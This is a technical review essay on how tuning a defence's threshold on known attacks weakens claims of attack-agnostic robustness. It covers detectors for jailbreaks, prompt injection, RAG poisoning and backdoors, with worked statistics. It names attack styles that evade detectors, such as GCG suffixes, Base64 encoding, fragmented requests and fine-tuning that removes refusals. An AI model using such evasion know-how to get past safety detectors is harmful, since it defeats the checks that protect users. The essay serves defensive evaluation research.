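# Tuning Defence Thresholds on Known Attacks: What It Does to Claims of Attack-Agnostic Robustness

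## Thresholds, attacks and the meaning of "attack-agnostic"

Many defences for AI systems give an input, a document or a whole model a suspicion score and act when that score exceeds a threshold. They guard against several kinds of attack. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules. Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a model will read. Poisoning puts corrupted examples into training data or into a database that a model consults. Some poisoning plants a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Nobody can collect examples of every attack in advance, so researchers value defences that do not depend on which attack is used, and often call them attack-agnostic.

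Such a defence needs a threshold for deciding when a score is too high. If its developers choose that threshold by looking at attacks, the defence depends on those attacks. Whether this matters depends on which attacks they used and what they then claim.

### From a score to a decision

*Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) describes a simple detector that guards a text classifier against product reviews with hidden instructions that hijack the label. The classifier labels each review, for example as "positive" or "negative", and returns a probability for each label. The detector's score is 1 − p_max, where p_max is the largest of these probabilities, so the score is high when no label has a high probability. To set the threshold, the defender gathers a calibration sample of n benign inputs (ordinary ones, with no attack), sorts their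 scores from low to high and takes the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the false-alarm rate that human reviewers can handle. With 199 benign inputs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 190th score. Any input that scores higher raises an alarm. If new benign inputs come from the same source as the sample, each has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm, averaged over the possible calibration samples.

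This procedure, called benign-only calibration, uses no attacks, and its guarantee covers only benign inputs. A hijack that leaves the classifier confident in the wrong label gets a low score and passes.

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of attack inputs that it flags; the rest are misses. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) points out that when the scores and threshold are frozen, neither rate depends on how common attacks are in the traffic. The attack success rate, by contrast, is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the outcome they wanted. A missed attack may still fail because the hidden instruction does not change the label, and a filter that removes four out of five poisoned documents may leave one that is enough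 for the attack to succeed.

AUROC, the most common summary of a detector, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack input scores above a random benign one, so 1.0 means that every attack outscores every benign input, and 0.5 is chance. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas et al., 2024) observes that a high AUROC suggests a good threshold exists, but does not ensure that it is easy to find. *Diff-DDoS* (2026), on detecting attacks on 5G networks, contains an extreme case. For one attack, a flood of text messages, the detector had an AUROC of 1.0, but at the default threshold of 0.5 its F1 score (the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks) was 4.82%. Nearly all the attacks had scored above the benign traffic but below 0.5. The researchers used half of the 168 attack images to move the threshold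 to 0.05, and F1 on the other half rose to 99.55% with no false positives. Because the detector separated attacks from benign traffic so well, a threshold set at the highest benign score would probably have worked as well, without any attack data. Benign data alone will not always be enough. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes several families of jailbreak for which detectors have a high AUROC but flag few attacks at a threshold calibrated to a 5% false-positive rate.

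Researchers normally choose a threshold on validation data and report results on separate test data. *AgentRedBench* (2026), which includes a detector for malicious instructions in the data that AI agents fetch from other software, picks the threshold with the best F1 on the validation data, freezes it and reports every detection figure at that threshold. It contrasts this with "an oracle-optimal sweep", which would use the test answers to find the best threshold. Splitting the data this way guards against fitting the threshold to particular examples, but not against fitting it to a particular kind of attack if that kind appears in both the validation and test data.

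### How attack examples get into the threshold

The limitation is that researchers build a defence's score without attack examples and present the defence as attack-agnostic, but then pick its threshold on validation data that contain an attack, perhaps the strongest one known. They apply that threshold to everything else.

*HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) follows most of this pattern, though it does not describe its calibration attack as the strongest. It checks whether a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, contains a backdoor. Poisoned training tends to make a model overproduce the attacker's target word, such as "dog", even when no trigger is present. HalluProbe adds noise to 100 ordinary images, decodes the model's answers in a way that exaggerates its hallucinations, and collects the words that do not appear when hallucinations are suppressed. The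 score is the share of the most frequent such word minus the share of the runner-up. Under the threat model, the defender has no access to the trigger, the target word, the poisoned samples or the attack's implementation, and the score requires none of them. But the threshold, 0.023, is the value that best separated clean models from backdoored ones in an independent set, where the backdoors all came from BadNet, an early attack whose trigger is a small patch on the image.

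Guo and colleagues fixed the threshold at that value, 0.023, and tested it on six attacks and three models. On one of the models, LLaVA-NeXT, the method caught all 24 BadNet backdoors and 19 of 24 from Color backdoor, an attack that hides its trigger in the image's colours, with one false alarm among 24 clean models in each test. The threshold may not be to blame for the five misses, since Color backdoor may be harder to separate at any threshold. For all six attacks, accuracy stayed level when the researchers varied the threshold around 0.023. So the value seems to have transferred well, and the claim that the method needs no prior knowledge of the trigger holds for the model under examination. But whoever set the threshold had a working attack available. Attack examples can also shape the score itself. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) claim that *BiRD*, their filter for poisoned documents,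 makes no assumptions about the attack strategy, but they found the ranking pattern it relies on by studying documents from two known attacks.

Authors have conceded similar points. In the limitations section of *PoisonedParrot*, Panaitescu-Liess, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2025) write that "a reliable method for identifying an optimal threshold is crucial". They add that a defence's success against stronger versions of their attack does not guarantee resilience against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with the defence in mind. They do not connect the two remarks. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018), which presents a defence for image classifiers, acknowledges that the best settings for one attack may not be the best for another. It then searches for a single setting and uses it against all the attacks.

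*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) is the most explicit about which attacks its bound covers. Its system certifies an image as authentic when the image's score is high enough, so an attacker tries to raise a fake's score. The researchers attack a set of fakes themselves, changing each pixel by a small bounded amount, and set the threshold so that only a share α of the attacked fakes would pass. They say the resulting bound holds against "the calibration attack", and that a defender who expects a different attack should recalibrate with it. They also tried 24 everyday transformations, such as cropping and compression, and none pushed a fake past the threshold. This is useful evidence about ordinary handling of images, but it doesn't show what a differently designed attack would do.

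*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) raises the general worry that thresholds researchers choose after seeing the data "tend to be set where the data already lie". Almost any defence can look effective if researchers have enough configurations to choose from.

### Three claims behind one word

When Chhabra, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Attack Agnostic Adversarial Defense via Visual Imperceptible Bound*, call their method attack-agnostic, they explain that it "does not require any knowledge of the attack algorithm". Readers can take the word in at least three ways:

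- Attack-free score: the researchers built the score without attack data.
- Attack-free tuning: they chose every setting without attack data, the threshold included.
- Protection across attacks: the measured protection holds whichever attack comes.

An attack-free score does not guarantee either of the other two properties. The defence acts on an input x when its score s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose that s was developed without using any attacks, but that the researchers choose τ to maximise accuracy on a validation set containing attack A. The tuning is then not attack-free. Using attack B instead could have produced a different τ, and the defence would then have treated every input with a score between the two thresholds differently.

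The detection rate for attack B is the probability that s(x) > τ when x comes from B. Building s without B doesn't determine where B's scores fall. If they fall among the benign scores, no threshold with a tolerable false-positive rate will detect many of B's inputs.

Attack-free tuning does not guarantee protection across attacks either. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) presents a detector for attackers who copy a language model by sending it many queries and training on the replies. The detector was calibrated on benign traffic and performed strongly across 14 pairings of attackers with normal users. The paper nonetheless describes its results as an "attack-label-free monitoring baseline" rather than a complete defence against an attacker who knows the system fully and adapts to it. A defence can also protect across attacks without attack-free tuning,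 as the plateau in HalluProbe's accuracy suggests. Whether a defence protects across attacks has to be tested, and tests settle this only for the attacks they include.

### Five levels of attack knowledge

Attack-informed tuning comes in degrees. What counts is the information that went into choosing the settings, compared with the attack in the test.

| Level | What informed the choice of settings | Typical procedure |
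|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benign data only | Take a high percentile of benign scores |
| 2 | Benign data plus an assumed size or form of attack | Simulate changes within an assumed limit |
| 3 | Examples of other attacks | Tune on known attacks, test on a held-out one |
| 4 | Validation examples of the tested attack | Tune on some examples of the attack, test on the rest |
| 5 | The test examples themselves | Keep whichever threshold gives the best test result |

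Level 1 is common enough to show that it is practical. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of about 100 benign prompts and detects 99–100% of backdoored prompts, with false-positive rates between 5% and 8%. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) defends retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents fetched from a database. It estimates a threshold of 26.2 from benign questions in one dataset with one model, and tests the defence against five attacks. *TopoGuard* (2026), also on RAG, correctly argues that attack labels are "not mathematically required" for hitting a target false-positive rate. It reports that leaving the labels out changed the detection rate by less than 0.07 percentage points in all eight settings. We can infer little from this about attack-informed tuning in general, because *TopoGuard* used the labels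 only to confirm the false-positive target, not to increase detection.

Benign-only calibration needs data known to be benign. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), the defender is auditing a training set with possibly poisoned labels and has no trusted part to start from. One automatic rule that uses only the scores still found more than 90% of the poisoned examples, but it deleted roughly twice as much data as a cut placed to find exactly 90%. The paper uses that cut to compare methods and calls it "an oracle operating point, not a rule". The study of model extraction found a related weakness. When attackers supplied 5–10% of the supposedly benign reference traffic, false positives could rise sharply, or attacks could blend in.

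The defence of Chhabra and colleagues belongs at level 2. For each image, they find the nearest image of a different class and take at most half the distance between the two as the limit within which the image still looks like itself. They then train the model to give the same answer when they add random noise of that scale to the image. The training uses no attack algorithm, but it assumes that attackers will keep their changes too small to see. A conspicuous sticker on a road sign would violate that assumption.

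At level 3, the tuner has real attacks, but not the one used in the test. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) monitors a stream of jailbreak prompts for signs of a new source. It chooses the smallest threshold that keeps alarms on known sources under two preset caps, and uses no data from the held-out source. *Pick your Poison* (2023) simulates what a defender might do in practice. The defender poisons their own model with BadNets, measures how well each setting suppresses the attack, and keeps the best settings for every later experiment. Anyone with a published attack and a little clean data could do the same.

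The text-message flood in *Diff-DDoS* is at level 4, since the researchers tuned on half of the attack images and tested on the other half. At level 5, tuning and testing use the same data. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of released code for intrusion detection, found one system, MAGIC, whose code sets the threshold from the test results, and another, ThreaTrace, whose code repeats the training until the detection rate on the test data exceeds 0.8 and precision exceeds 0.7. In backdoor research, *TARE* (2026) notes that the threshold of ANP, a defence that prunes suspicious neurons, is chosen using the attack success rate on the test set, within a limit on lost accuracy. Figures obtained this way describe performance at the best threshold in hindsight, which a defender cannot know in advance.

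Dang and colleagues use nearly the same levels in their experiment. They tune monitors for image classifiers on ordinary data alone (level 1), on ordinary data plus threats other than the one being tested (level 3), and on sets that include the tested threat, with or without others (level 4). The match at level 1 is loose because their monitors look for wrong predictions, and classifiers already make some of those on ordinary data.

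A level describes a setting together with the attack it is tested on, so one defence can be at two levels in the same results table. A threshold tuned on the strongest attack is at level 4 when researchers test it on that attack and at level 3 when they test it on any other. An average over all attacks mixes the two levels. HalluProbe's headline accuracy of above 90% covers one attack that informed the threshold and five that did not.

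### What "strongest" means

The "strongest attack" can mean the one that succeeds most often against an undefended system or the one that is hardest for a given defence to detect, and these may be different attacks.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measures an attack's strength by the damage it does to the undefended model. It studies attacks that retrain an openly available language model until it stops refusing harmful requests. The defences change the model's training and involve no threshold, but choosing their settings raises the same problem. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately limited an attack to at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, then searched for the configuration that did the most damage to the undefended model. They tuned two defences against that configuration and searched again for the best attacks on the defended models. Tuning helped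 against the weakened attack in some cases. With a defence called Booster on the model Qwen3-8B, it reduced harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 in every configuration. Even when strength is measured on undefended models, the strongest attack varies from model to model. One retraining method did the most damage in 14 of the 21 models in the main comparison, and other attacks did the most in the remaining seven.

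Ranking attacks by how hard they are to detect gives another order. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) applies one jailbreak detector to several attacks. Prompts from GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters to a request, score 0.79 on average, and requests encoded in Base64 score 0.63. A threshold of 0.25 works for both. Detecting DrAttack, which breaks a request into harmless-looking fragments, requires a threshold of 0.03. A developer who tuned on GCG because it did the most damage to unprotected models would have had no reason to set the threshold that low.

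How hard an attack is to detect also depends on the score used to detect it. A detector based on odd strings of characters would probably catch GCG easily, while Base64 might be the hardest of the three for a detector based only on explicit harmful wording. Researchers therefore can't identify the hardest attack until they have a score, and even then they can identify only the hardest of those they have tried.

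## What statistics says about tuning a threshold on one attack

Suppose a developer has a finished score and three attacks to test it on. Benign scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for attacks A, B and C are also normal with the same standard deviation, but their means are 4, 2 and 1, so A is the easiest to detect and C the hardest. Real scores are seldom this simple, but normal curves make the arithmetic easy to check, and the problems below don't depend on them.

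### One score, three attacks

The developer has only examples of A and picks the threshold that maximises the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. Medical researchers often use this difference, called the Youden index, to choose cutoffs for diagnostic tests. If Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t, the false-positive rate at threshold t is 1 − Φ(t) and the detection rate for an attack with mean μ is 1 − Φ(t − μ), so the index is Φ(t) − Φ(t − μ). Raising t increases the index as long as the false-positive rate falls faster than the detection rate. The index is highest where the two bell curves cross, halfway between their means. Thiele and Hirschfeld (2023), in *Confidence intervals and sample size planning for optimal cutpoints*, give the same midpoint formula for two normal groups with equal spread. Tuning on A therefore gives a threshold of 2, while tuning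 on B would have given 1 and tuning on C would have given 0.5.

| How the developer sets the threshold | Threshold | Detection rate, A | Detection rate, B | Detection rate, C | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunes on A | 2.00 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Tunes on B | 1.00 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| Tunes on C | 0.50 | over 99.9% | 93.3% | 69.1% | 30.9% |
| Takes the 99th percentile of benign scores | 2.33 | 95.3% | 37.2% | 9.2% | 1.0% |

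A developer who tunes the threshold on A and tests on fresh examples of A will accurately report 97.7% detection with 2.3% false positives, but the same threshold misses half of B and 84% of C.

Only part of that shortfall comes from the threshold. For B, the index is 47.7 points at threshold 2 and 68.3 at B's own best threshold, so tuning on the wrong attack lowers the index by about 20.5 points. No threshold can recover the other 31.7 points between B's best index and a perfect 100, because B's scores overlap with the benign ones. For C, the threshold accounts for 24.7 points and the overlap for 61.7. The AUROC figures, 0.998 for A, 0.92 for B and 0.76 for C, reflect only the overlap.

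Every threshold in the table is also a percentile of the benign scores. A developer with no attack data who accepted 15.9% false positives would choose threshold 1 and get every detection rate in the second row, including 84.1% of B. Once the score is fixed, attack examples therefore can't increase detection at a given false-positive rate. They can only influence how many false positives the developer accepts. Moving from threshold 2 to threshold 1 adds nearly 14 points of false positives. That looks like a poor trade to a developer tuning on A, who gains only 2 points of detection, but a developer tuning on B gains 34. Measured comparisons between attack-tuned and benign-only thresholds are therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers give both false-positive rates.

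The spread of the tuning attack's scores also affects how well the defence detects other attacks. If A's scores kept their mean of 4 but had a standard deviation of 2, Thiele and Hirschfeld's formula for unequal spreads would put the threshold at 1.66. The defence would then detect 63% of B instead of 50%, with 4.8% false positives, although neither B nor the benign data had changed.

### The best case for tuning on a known attack

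Tuning on a single attack protects against all the others if every other attack has *stochastically higher* scores than the tuning attack. One set of scores is stochastically higher than another if, for every number t, it has at least as large a share above t. An attack's detection rate at threshold τ is the share of its scores above τ, so setting t = τ shows that the defence detects every other attack at least as often as the tuning attack. This holds however the developer chose τ, because the assumption covers every t.

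This is presumably the reasoning of people who tune on the strongest known attack and expect the threshold to catch weaker ones too. In the example, it works if the developer tunes on C. With equal spreads, a higher mean makes scores stochastically higher, so the 69.1% detection rate for C is a floor for A and B. But the floor is limited by the detection rate for the hardest attack, and here it comes with a 30.9% false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the floor is 9.2%.

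The argument fails when someone invents a stealthier attack. Suppose the developer knew only A and B and sensibly tuned on B, the harder one. The floor of 84.1% holds for A, but when C appears, the defence detects it only half the time. This can happen even if nobody designed C to evade this defence, though an attacker who knows which score the defence uses can look for such an attack.

A higher average score is not enough either. Suppose 70% of attack D's inputs score around 6, with the usual spread, and the other 30% look exactly like benign inputs. D's mean score is 4.2, which is higher than A's, but the defence detects only 70.7% of D's inputs at threshold 2.

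Something similar happens with a real detector. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) presents a score for spotting images that an attacker has subtly altered to fool a classifier. The paper's tests include FGSM, which alters the image in a single step, and AutoAttack, which combines several stronger methods. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector flags 88.9% of AutoAttack images and 84.8% of FGSM images. At 10% the order reverses, with 89.9% for AutoAttack and 94.1% for FGSM. At 50% the detector still misses 6% of AutoAttack images and almost no FGSM images. So neither attack's scores are stochastically higher than the other's. A developer who wants to tune on the harder attack needs to know roughly where the threshold will be before choosing between them.

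The proof also assumes that only high scores are suspicious. A defence that acts on scores below −2 as well as above 2 detects 97.7% of a tuning attack with mean −4. Another attack, with mean −1, has stochastically higher scores, but the defence detects only 16% of it because its scores are closer to the benign ones. For such a defence, the other attack's scores have to be farther from the benign centre than the tuning attack's. The score of Yun and colleagues already measures distance in this way. It adds the squares of two normalised measurements, so an unusual value in either direction raises it. In the running example, acting on scores below −2 as well as above 2 would double the false-positive rate to about 4.6%.

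The ordering argument requires tuning on the attack that is hardest to detect, but developers who pick the most successful attack may get the easiest to detect. PGD, which repeats FGSM's step many times, reduces the accuracy of Yun and colleagues' undefended classifier to 0%, while FGSM reduces it to 25.8%. Yet at a 5% false-positive rate, their detector flags 99.3% of PGD images and 84.8% of FGSM images. They report results on both attacks at four false-positive rates (5%, 10%, 25% and 50%). Of these, the Youden index is highest at 5% for PGD and at 10% for FGSM. A developer who used the index to tune on PGD would therefore choose 5%, where the detector's FGSM detection rate is 9 percentage points lower than at 10%.

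Missing an FGSM image matters less than missing a PGD image, because the classifier may still label the FGSM image correctly. Yun and colleagues also count an attack as defeated when that happens. By this measure, the defended system withstands 90.8% of FGSM images and 99.3% of PGD images at the 5% setting. The gap between the two attacks shrinks by almost half, but PGD remains easier to stop.

An older study, *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN* (Santhanam and Grnarova, 2018), found a more regular pattern, in which the attacks that reduced a classifier's accuracy the most also tended to receive the highest suspicion scores from the paper's detector. If this holds for a given score, the inequality is reversed. The most successful attack has the stochastically highest scores, so its detection rate is an upper bound on the detection rates of the other attacks.

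### Sampling error and the wrong attack

A tuned threshold can also overfit. If the developer tunes it on a small sample of attack A, it may fit the quirks of that sample and do worse on new examples of A. Overfitting is easy to confuse with dependence on the attack type because in both cases the detection rate falls after tuning. More examples of A will fix the overfitting but will not help with B.

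Medical researchers have measured this kind of overfitting. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, pooled questionnaire data on 44,503 people, of whom 4,541 had major depression. Treating the pool as the whole population, they drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes and picked the cutoff with the best Youden index in each sample. With 100 people per sample, the detection rate at the chosen cutoff was on average 6.4 points higher than the true rate at the population's best cutoff. The excess fell to 4.9 points with 200 people, 2.2 with 500 and 1.8 with 1,000. Only about one person in ten had depression, so a sample of 100 contained around ten cases, and a developer with 100 attack examples should expect less overfitting than these samples of 100 showed.

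The cutoffs also vary considerably. Thiele and Hirschfeld cite a review of another depression questionnaire in which 27 studies found 17 different "optimal" cutoffs, ranging from 7 to 27. They attribute part of this variation to small samples, one of which had only six positive cases. They also note that the most common method, trying every cutoff and keeping the best, gives less stable results than methods that smooth the data or that assume normal distributions when that assumption is correct.

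For sampling error there is a general bound. Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved a version of it in 1956 with an unspecified constant, and Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, found the best possible one. Let F(t) be the true share of an attack's scores at or below t, and let F̂(t) be the share in a sample of n independent examples. Then the probability that √n · |F̂(t) − F(t)| exceeds λ for any t at all is at most 2·exp(−2λ²). Setting this probability to δ and solving gives a margin of error of

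√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The detection rate at threshold t is 1 − F(t), so the same margin of error applies to it. For n = 200 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is √(3.689/400), or about 9.6 percentage points. With 1,000 examples it is 4.3 points, and a 1-point margin requires more than 18,000 examples.

The bound is useful here because it covers every threshold at once. A developer can try a thousand thresholds on the same 200 examples and keep the one with the best result, and with 95% confidence the measured detection rate is still within 9.6 points of the true one. A one-sided version, which only limits how far the measured rate can exceed the true one, reduces the margin to 8.7 points. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) establishes this version for all confidence levels, where Massart's needed a restriction. Because the bound has to cover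 every threshold, its margin is often pessimistic. If the developer had fixed the threshold at 2 before seeing any data, the detection rate measured on 200 fresh examples of A would normally be within about 2 points of 97.7%.

None of this applies to attack B. *One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions* (Underwood and Paillusson, 2024) covers the case where the sample comes from one distribution and the question concerns another. As the sample grows, the largest gap between it and the other distribution approaches the largest true gap between the two distributions instead of shrinking to zero. The detection rates for A and B differ most at threshold 3, by 68.3 points. With 95% confidence, the largest gap between the measured curve for A and the true curve for B will be within 9.6 points of 68.3 for 200 examples of A, and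 within 0.14 points for a million. A very large validation set of one attack therefore gives precise detection rates for that attack only.

Sampling error and attack type can also make each other worse. The Youden index for A peaks at 95.4 points at threshold 2 and falls only to 93.7 at 1.6 and 2.4, so a small sample of A could easily lead the developer to any threshold in that range. The choice would barely matter on A, but the detection rate on B drops from 66% at 1.6 to 34% at 2.4. When the tuning attack is easier to detect, its examples constrain the threshold less, and detection of harder attacks depends more on which examples happened to be sampled.

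### Setting the threshold from benign data

The benign-only calibration described earlier for the prompt-injection detector doesn't require choosing an attack. For a target false-positive rate α, it sets the threshold at the kth-lowest of n benign scores, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. With n = 199 and α = 1%, k is 198, so the threshold is the second-highest score.

Yun and colleagues use this rule and prove that it works. If a future benign input comes from the same source as the 199, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top two places, which has probability 2/200, or 1%. Ties can only make false positives rarer. With fewer than 99 benign inputs, a 1% target would require a position beyond the end of the list, so the threshold becomes infinite and the defence never acts.

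The 1% false-positive rate holds only on average over calibration sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress that this may not help a developer who has just one set, which could be an "unlucky" one. For n = 199, about 41% of calibration sets give a true false-positive rate above 1%, and about 9% give one above 2%. Bates and colleagues construct stricter rules that hold for a chosen share of developers, say 95%, and their experiments show that the stronger guarantee sometimes reduces detections. For a single target of 1%, a developer can also set the threshold at the highest of 299 benign scores, which keeps the true false-positive rate at or below 1% with 95% confidence.

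Yun and colleagues observed the same kind of spread in practice. They aimed for 5% false positives and repeated the calibration 100 times at each sample size. With 100 benign images, the false positive rate on held-out images had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and in the worst 5% of runs it was above 8%. With 2,500 images, the standard deviation was a quarter of a percentage point.

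These guarantees hold only while the benign traffic stays the same, and none of them covers detection. In the running example, the ideal 1% threshold of 2.33 detects 95.3% of A but only 9.2% of C, and the developer could not discover this difference from the calibration data. Detection also varies with the calibration sample. With 199 benign inputs, the detection rate for B is between 18% and 51% in nine calibration sets out of ten.

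Attacks hidden in the supposedly benign data do further harm, as the study of model extraction found. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that hidden attacks usually have high scores and push the threshold up, so false positives fall below the target and the defence becomes too lenient. If 5% of the calibration data were really examples of A, the threshold in the running example would move from 2.33 to about 4.84, and the detection rate for A would drop from 95% to 20%. Contamination with unusually low scores would instead increase false positives, but at the same 5% the rate would only rise from 1% to about 1.05%. The upward shift in the threshold depends on the contaminating inputs scoring higher than the benign ones. One of the paper's conditions for this is that they are "not adversarial", which is hard to assume when someone is attacking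 the system.

Knowledge of an attack can also enter through the choice of α, the acceptable false-positive rate. An operator can base α on a budget, such as the number of alerts that staff can review, or on attack results. Yun and colleagues show how an operator might use attack results. For FGSM, they multiply the share of clean images that the system handles correctly by the share of attacked images that it withstands. Overall accuracy can't fall below this product, whatever the share of attacks in the traffic, and among the false-positive rates they tested, the product is highest at 10%. If attacks make up at most 1% of the traffic, a tighter lower bound applies, which is highest at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, the detector flags only 58% of FGSM images. The formula that turns α into a threshold uses no attacks, but an operator who took α from this analysis would be tuning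 on FGSM.

### The argument that any attack will do

In 2018, Santhanam and Grnarova made the bolder claim that it doesn't matter which attack is used to set the threshold. Their detector, *cowboy*, uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces artificial images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. They train both networks on real images, without any attacks, and then use the discriminator's output to judge new images. A low output means an image looks unnatural, so the suspicion score is the output with its sign reversed.

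The argument for tuning on one attack is that attacks move images out of the region where natural images lie, and the discriminator rates such images as unnatural. If two different attacks move images to the same region, those images will get similar scores. The developer can therefore set the threshold using examples from any convenient attack, such as FGSM. The simplest version uses the average score of the attacked images as the threshold.

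The conclusion follows if the attacks produce the same scores, because tuning on any of them then gives the same threshold and the same detection rate. But A, B and C produce different scores, and the averaging rule gives threshold 4 from A, 2 from B and 1 from C. A developer who happened to use A would detect half of A, 2.3% of B and 0.1% of C, with practically no false positives. One who used C would detect 99.9% of A, 84.1% of B and 50% of C, with 15.9% false positives. The choice of attack therefore matters a great deal, and it matters more under the averaging rule than under the Youden index, because the threshold moves by the full distance between the attacks' means instead of half of it.

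Setting the threshold at the average score of the attacked examples is questionable in any case, because if the scores are symmetrically distributed, it misses half of those examples. Santhanam and Grnarova mention moving the threshold from the average towards the score of the least suspicious attacked image, but warn that a single outlier could then distort it. With 200 examples of A, the lowest score would typically be about 1.25. A threshold at that score detects 77% of B and 40% of C, with nearly 11% false positives. It would also keep falling as the developer collected more examples, so the sample size would become a hidden setting.

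The argument still holds if the attacks land in different regions, as long as all the others score at least as high as the one used to set the threshold. This is the ordering condition again. Whether it is met depends on which attack the developer uses, so "any attack" would have to be changed to "the least suspicious attack".

Santhanam and Grnarova plot the discriminator's scores for five attacks on four image datasets, and attacked images consistently score as less natural than real ones. This supports the claim that the attacks' scores fall on the same side of the benign scores, as those of A, B and C do. For the attacks to share a threshold, their scores would also have to fall in the same place, and the paper's observation that more damaging attacks look more suspicious suggests that they do not. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, PGD cut the classifier's accuracy from 97% to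 2%, FGSM to 12%, and a gentler attack called VAM only to 32%. If the more damaging attacks also looked more suspicious there, a threshold at FGSM's average score would catch most of the PGD images and miss most of the VAM ones.

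## Experiments that vary the data used for tuning

The normal-curve example shows how tuning on the wrong attack can weaken a defence, but not by how much in practice. Researchers can measure this by keeping the score fixed, changing only the data used to set the threshold, and testing every resulting threshold on the same inputs. Dang and colleagues did this on a large scale in 2024.

### Four tuning sets for the same monitors

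The monitors check an image classifier's predictions and reject those that are probably wrong. There are 24 monitors, one for each combination of four scoring methods and six classifiers (two network designs, each trained on three image collections). One scoring method uses the classifier's highest label probability, and another measures how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from the typical one for each class.

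Each monitor faced nine threats, which makes 216 cases. Three threats were sets of images from classes that the classifier had never learned. Three were degraded images (brightened, pixelated or blurred). Only three were attacks: FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label. In every case, the researchers chose the threshold with four different tuning sets:

- ordinary images only
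- ordinary images and the tested threat
- ordinary images and the eight other threats
- ordinary images and all nine threats.

The test set for a given case never changed. It contained ordinary images and images of the tested threat, none of which the researchers had used for tuning.

The six classifiers mislabel between 7% and 27% of ordinary images, so even a developer without threat data has examples of what the monitor should reject. Someone who calibrates a jailbreak detector on benign prompts has no such examples.

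The researchers also needed an objective that balances missed errors against needless rejections. They first used F1, but in 116 of 864 runs it produced a threshold so low that the monitor rejected everything. This happens when wrong predictions dominate the tuning set. If a share p of the predictions are wrong, a monitor that rejects everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), or 0.89 when p = 0.8.

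They therefore tried two other objectives. The first was still F1, but with examples of the rarer kind repeated to make the tuning set more balanced. The second was the g-mean, which is the geometric mean of the share of wrong predictions rejected and the share of correct predictions accepted. A monitor that rejects everything has a g-mean of 0. Two objectives, four tuning sets and 216 cases gave 1,728 runs.

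Tuning on ordinary images and the tested threat worked best. But once the tuning set contained the eight other threats, adding the tested one made no significant difference. Dang and colleagues attribute this to dilution. They used half of the tested threat's images for tuning and all the images of the others, so if the nine sets were equally large, the tested threat supplied one in 17 of the threat images used for tuning. Under the levels of attack knowledge described earlier, a threshold tuned on a broad mixture is formally at level 4 for every attack in the mixture, but it may perform as if it were at level 3.

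Adding the eight other threats to the ordinary images improved the results when the tuning objective was balanced F1, but worsened them when it was g-mean. The researchers then compared the better version of each approach, using g-mean to tune on ordinary images alone and balanced F1 to tune on ordinary images with other threats. Ordinary images alone did better on g-mean (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰), and there was no significant difference in F1 (p = 0.2). Each approach had an advantage on the measure it was tuned for, so the lack of a significant difference in F1 counts in favour of ordinary images alone, which were tuned for g-mean. The paper recommends using them alone, with the g-mean objective, when the developer doesn't know which threats to expect.

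### How large the differences are

These findings rest on ranks and p-values, which show how consistently one tuning set beat another but not by how much. With 216 cases, even a tiny advantage gives a very low p-value if it appears nearly every time. Each classifier appears in 36 of the cases, so the cases are not independent and the p-values probably overstate the certainty.

Dang and colleagues released the raw results of all their runs, but the paper gives figures for only one case. In that case, a monitor based on distances between internal representations protects a classifier of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) against FGSM. The monitor separates wrong from correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.848.

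| Objective | Tuning set | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct predictions rejected | g-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced F1 | Ordinary images | 97.1% | 45.1% | 0.730 |
| Balanced F1 | Ordinary and FGSM | 90.9% | 31.9% | 0.787 |
| Balanced F1 | Ordinary and eight others | 93.7% | 35.1% | 0.780 |
| g-mean | Ordinary images | 90.9% | 31.9% | 0.787 |
| g-mean | Ordinary and FGSM | 87.9% | 28.7% | 0.791 |
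| g-mean | Ordinary and eight others | 61.3% | 15.7% | 0.719 |

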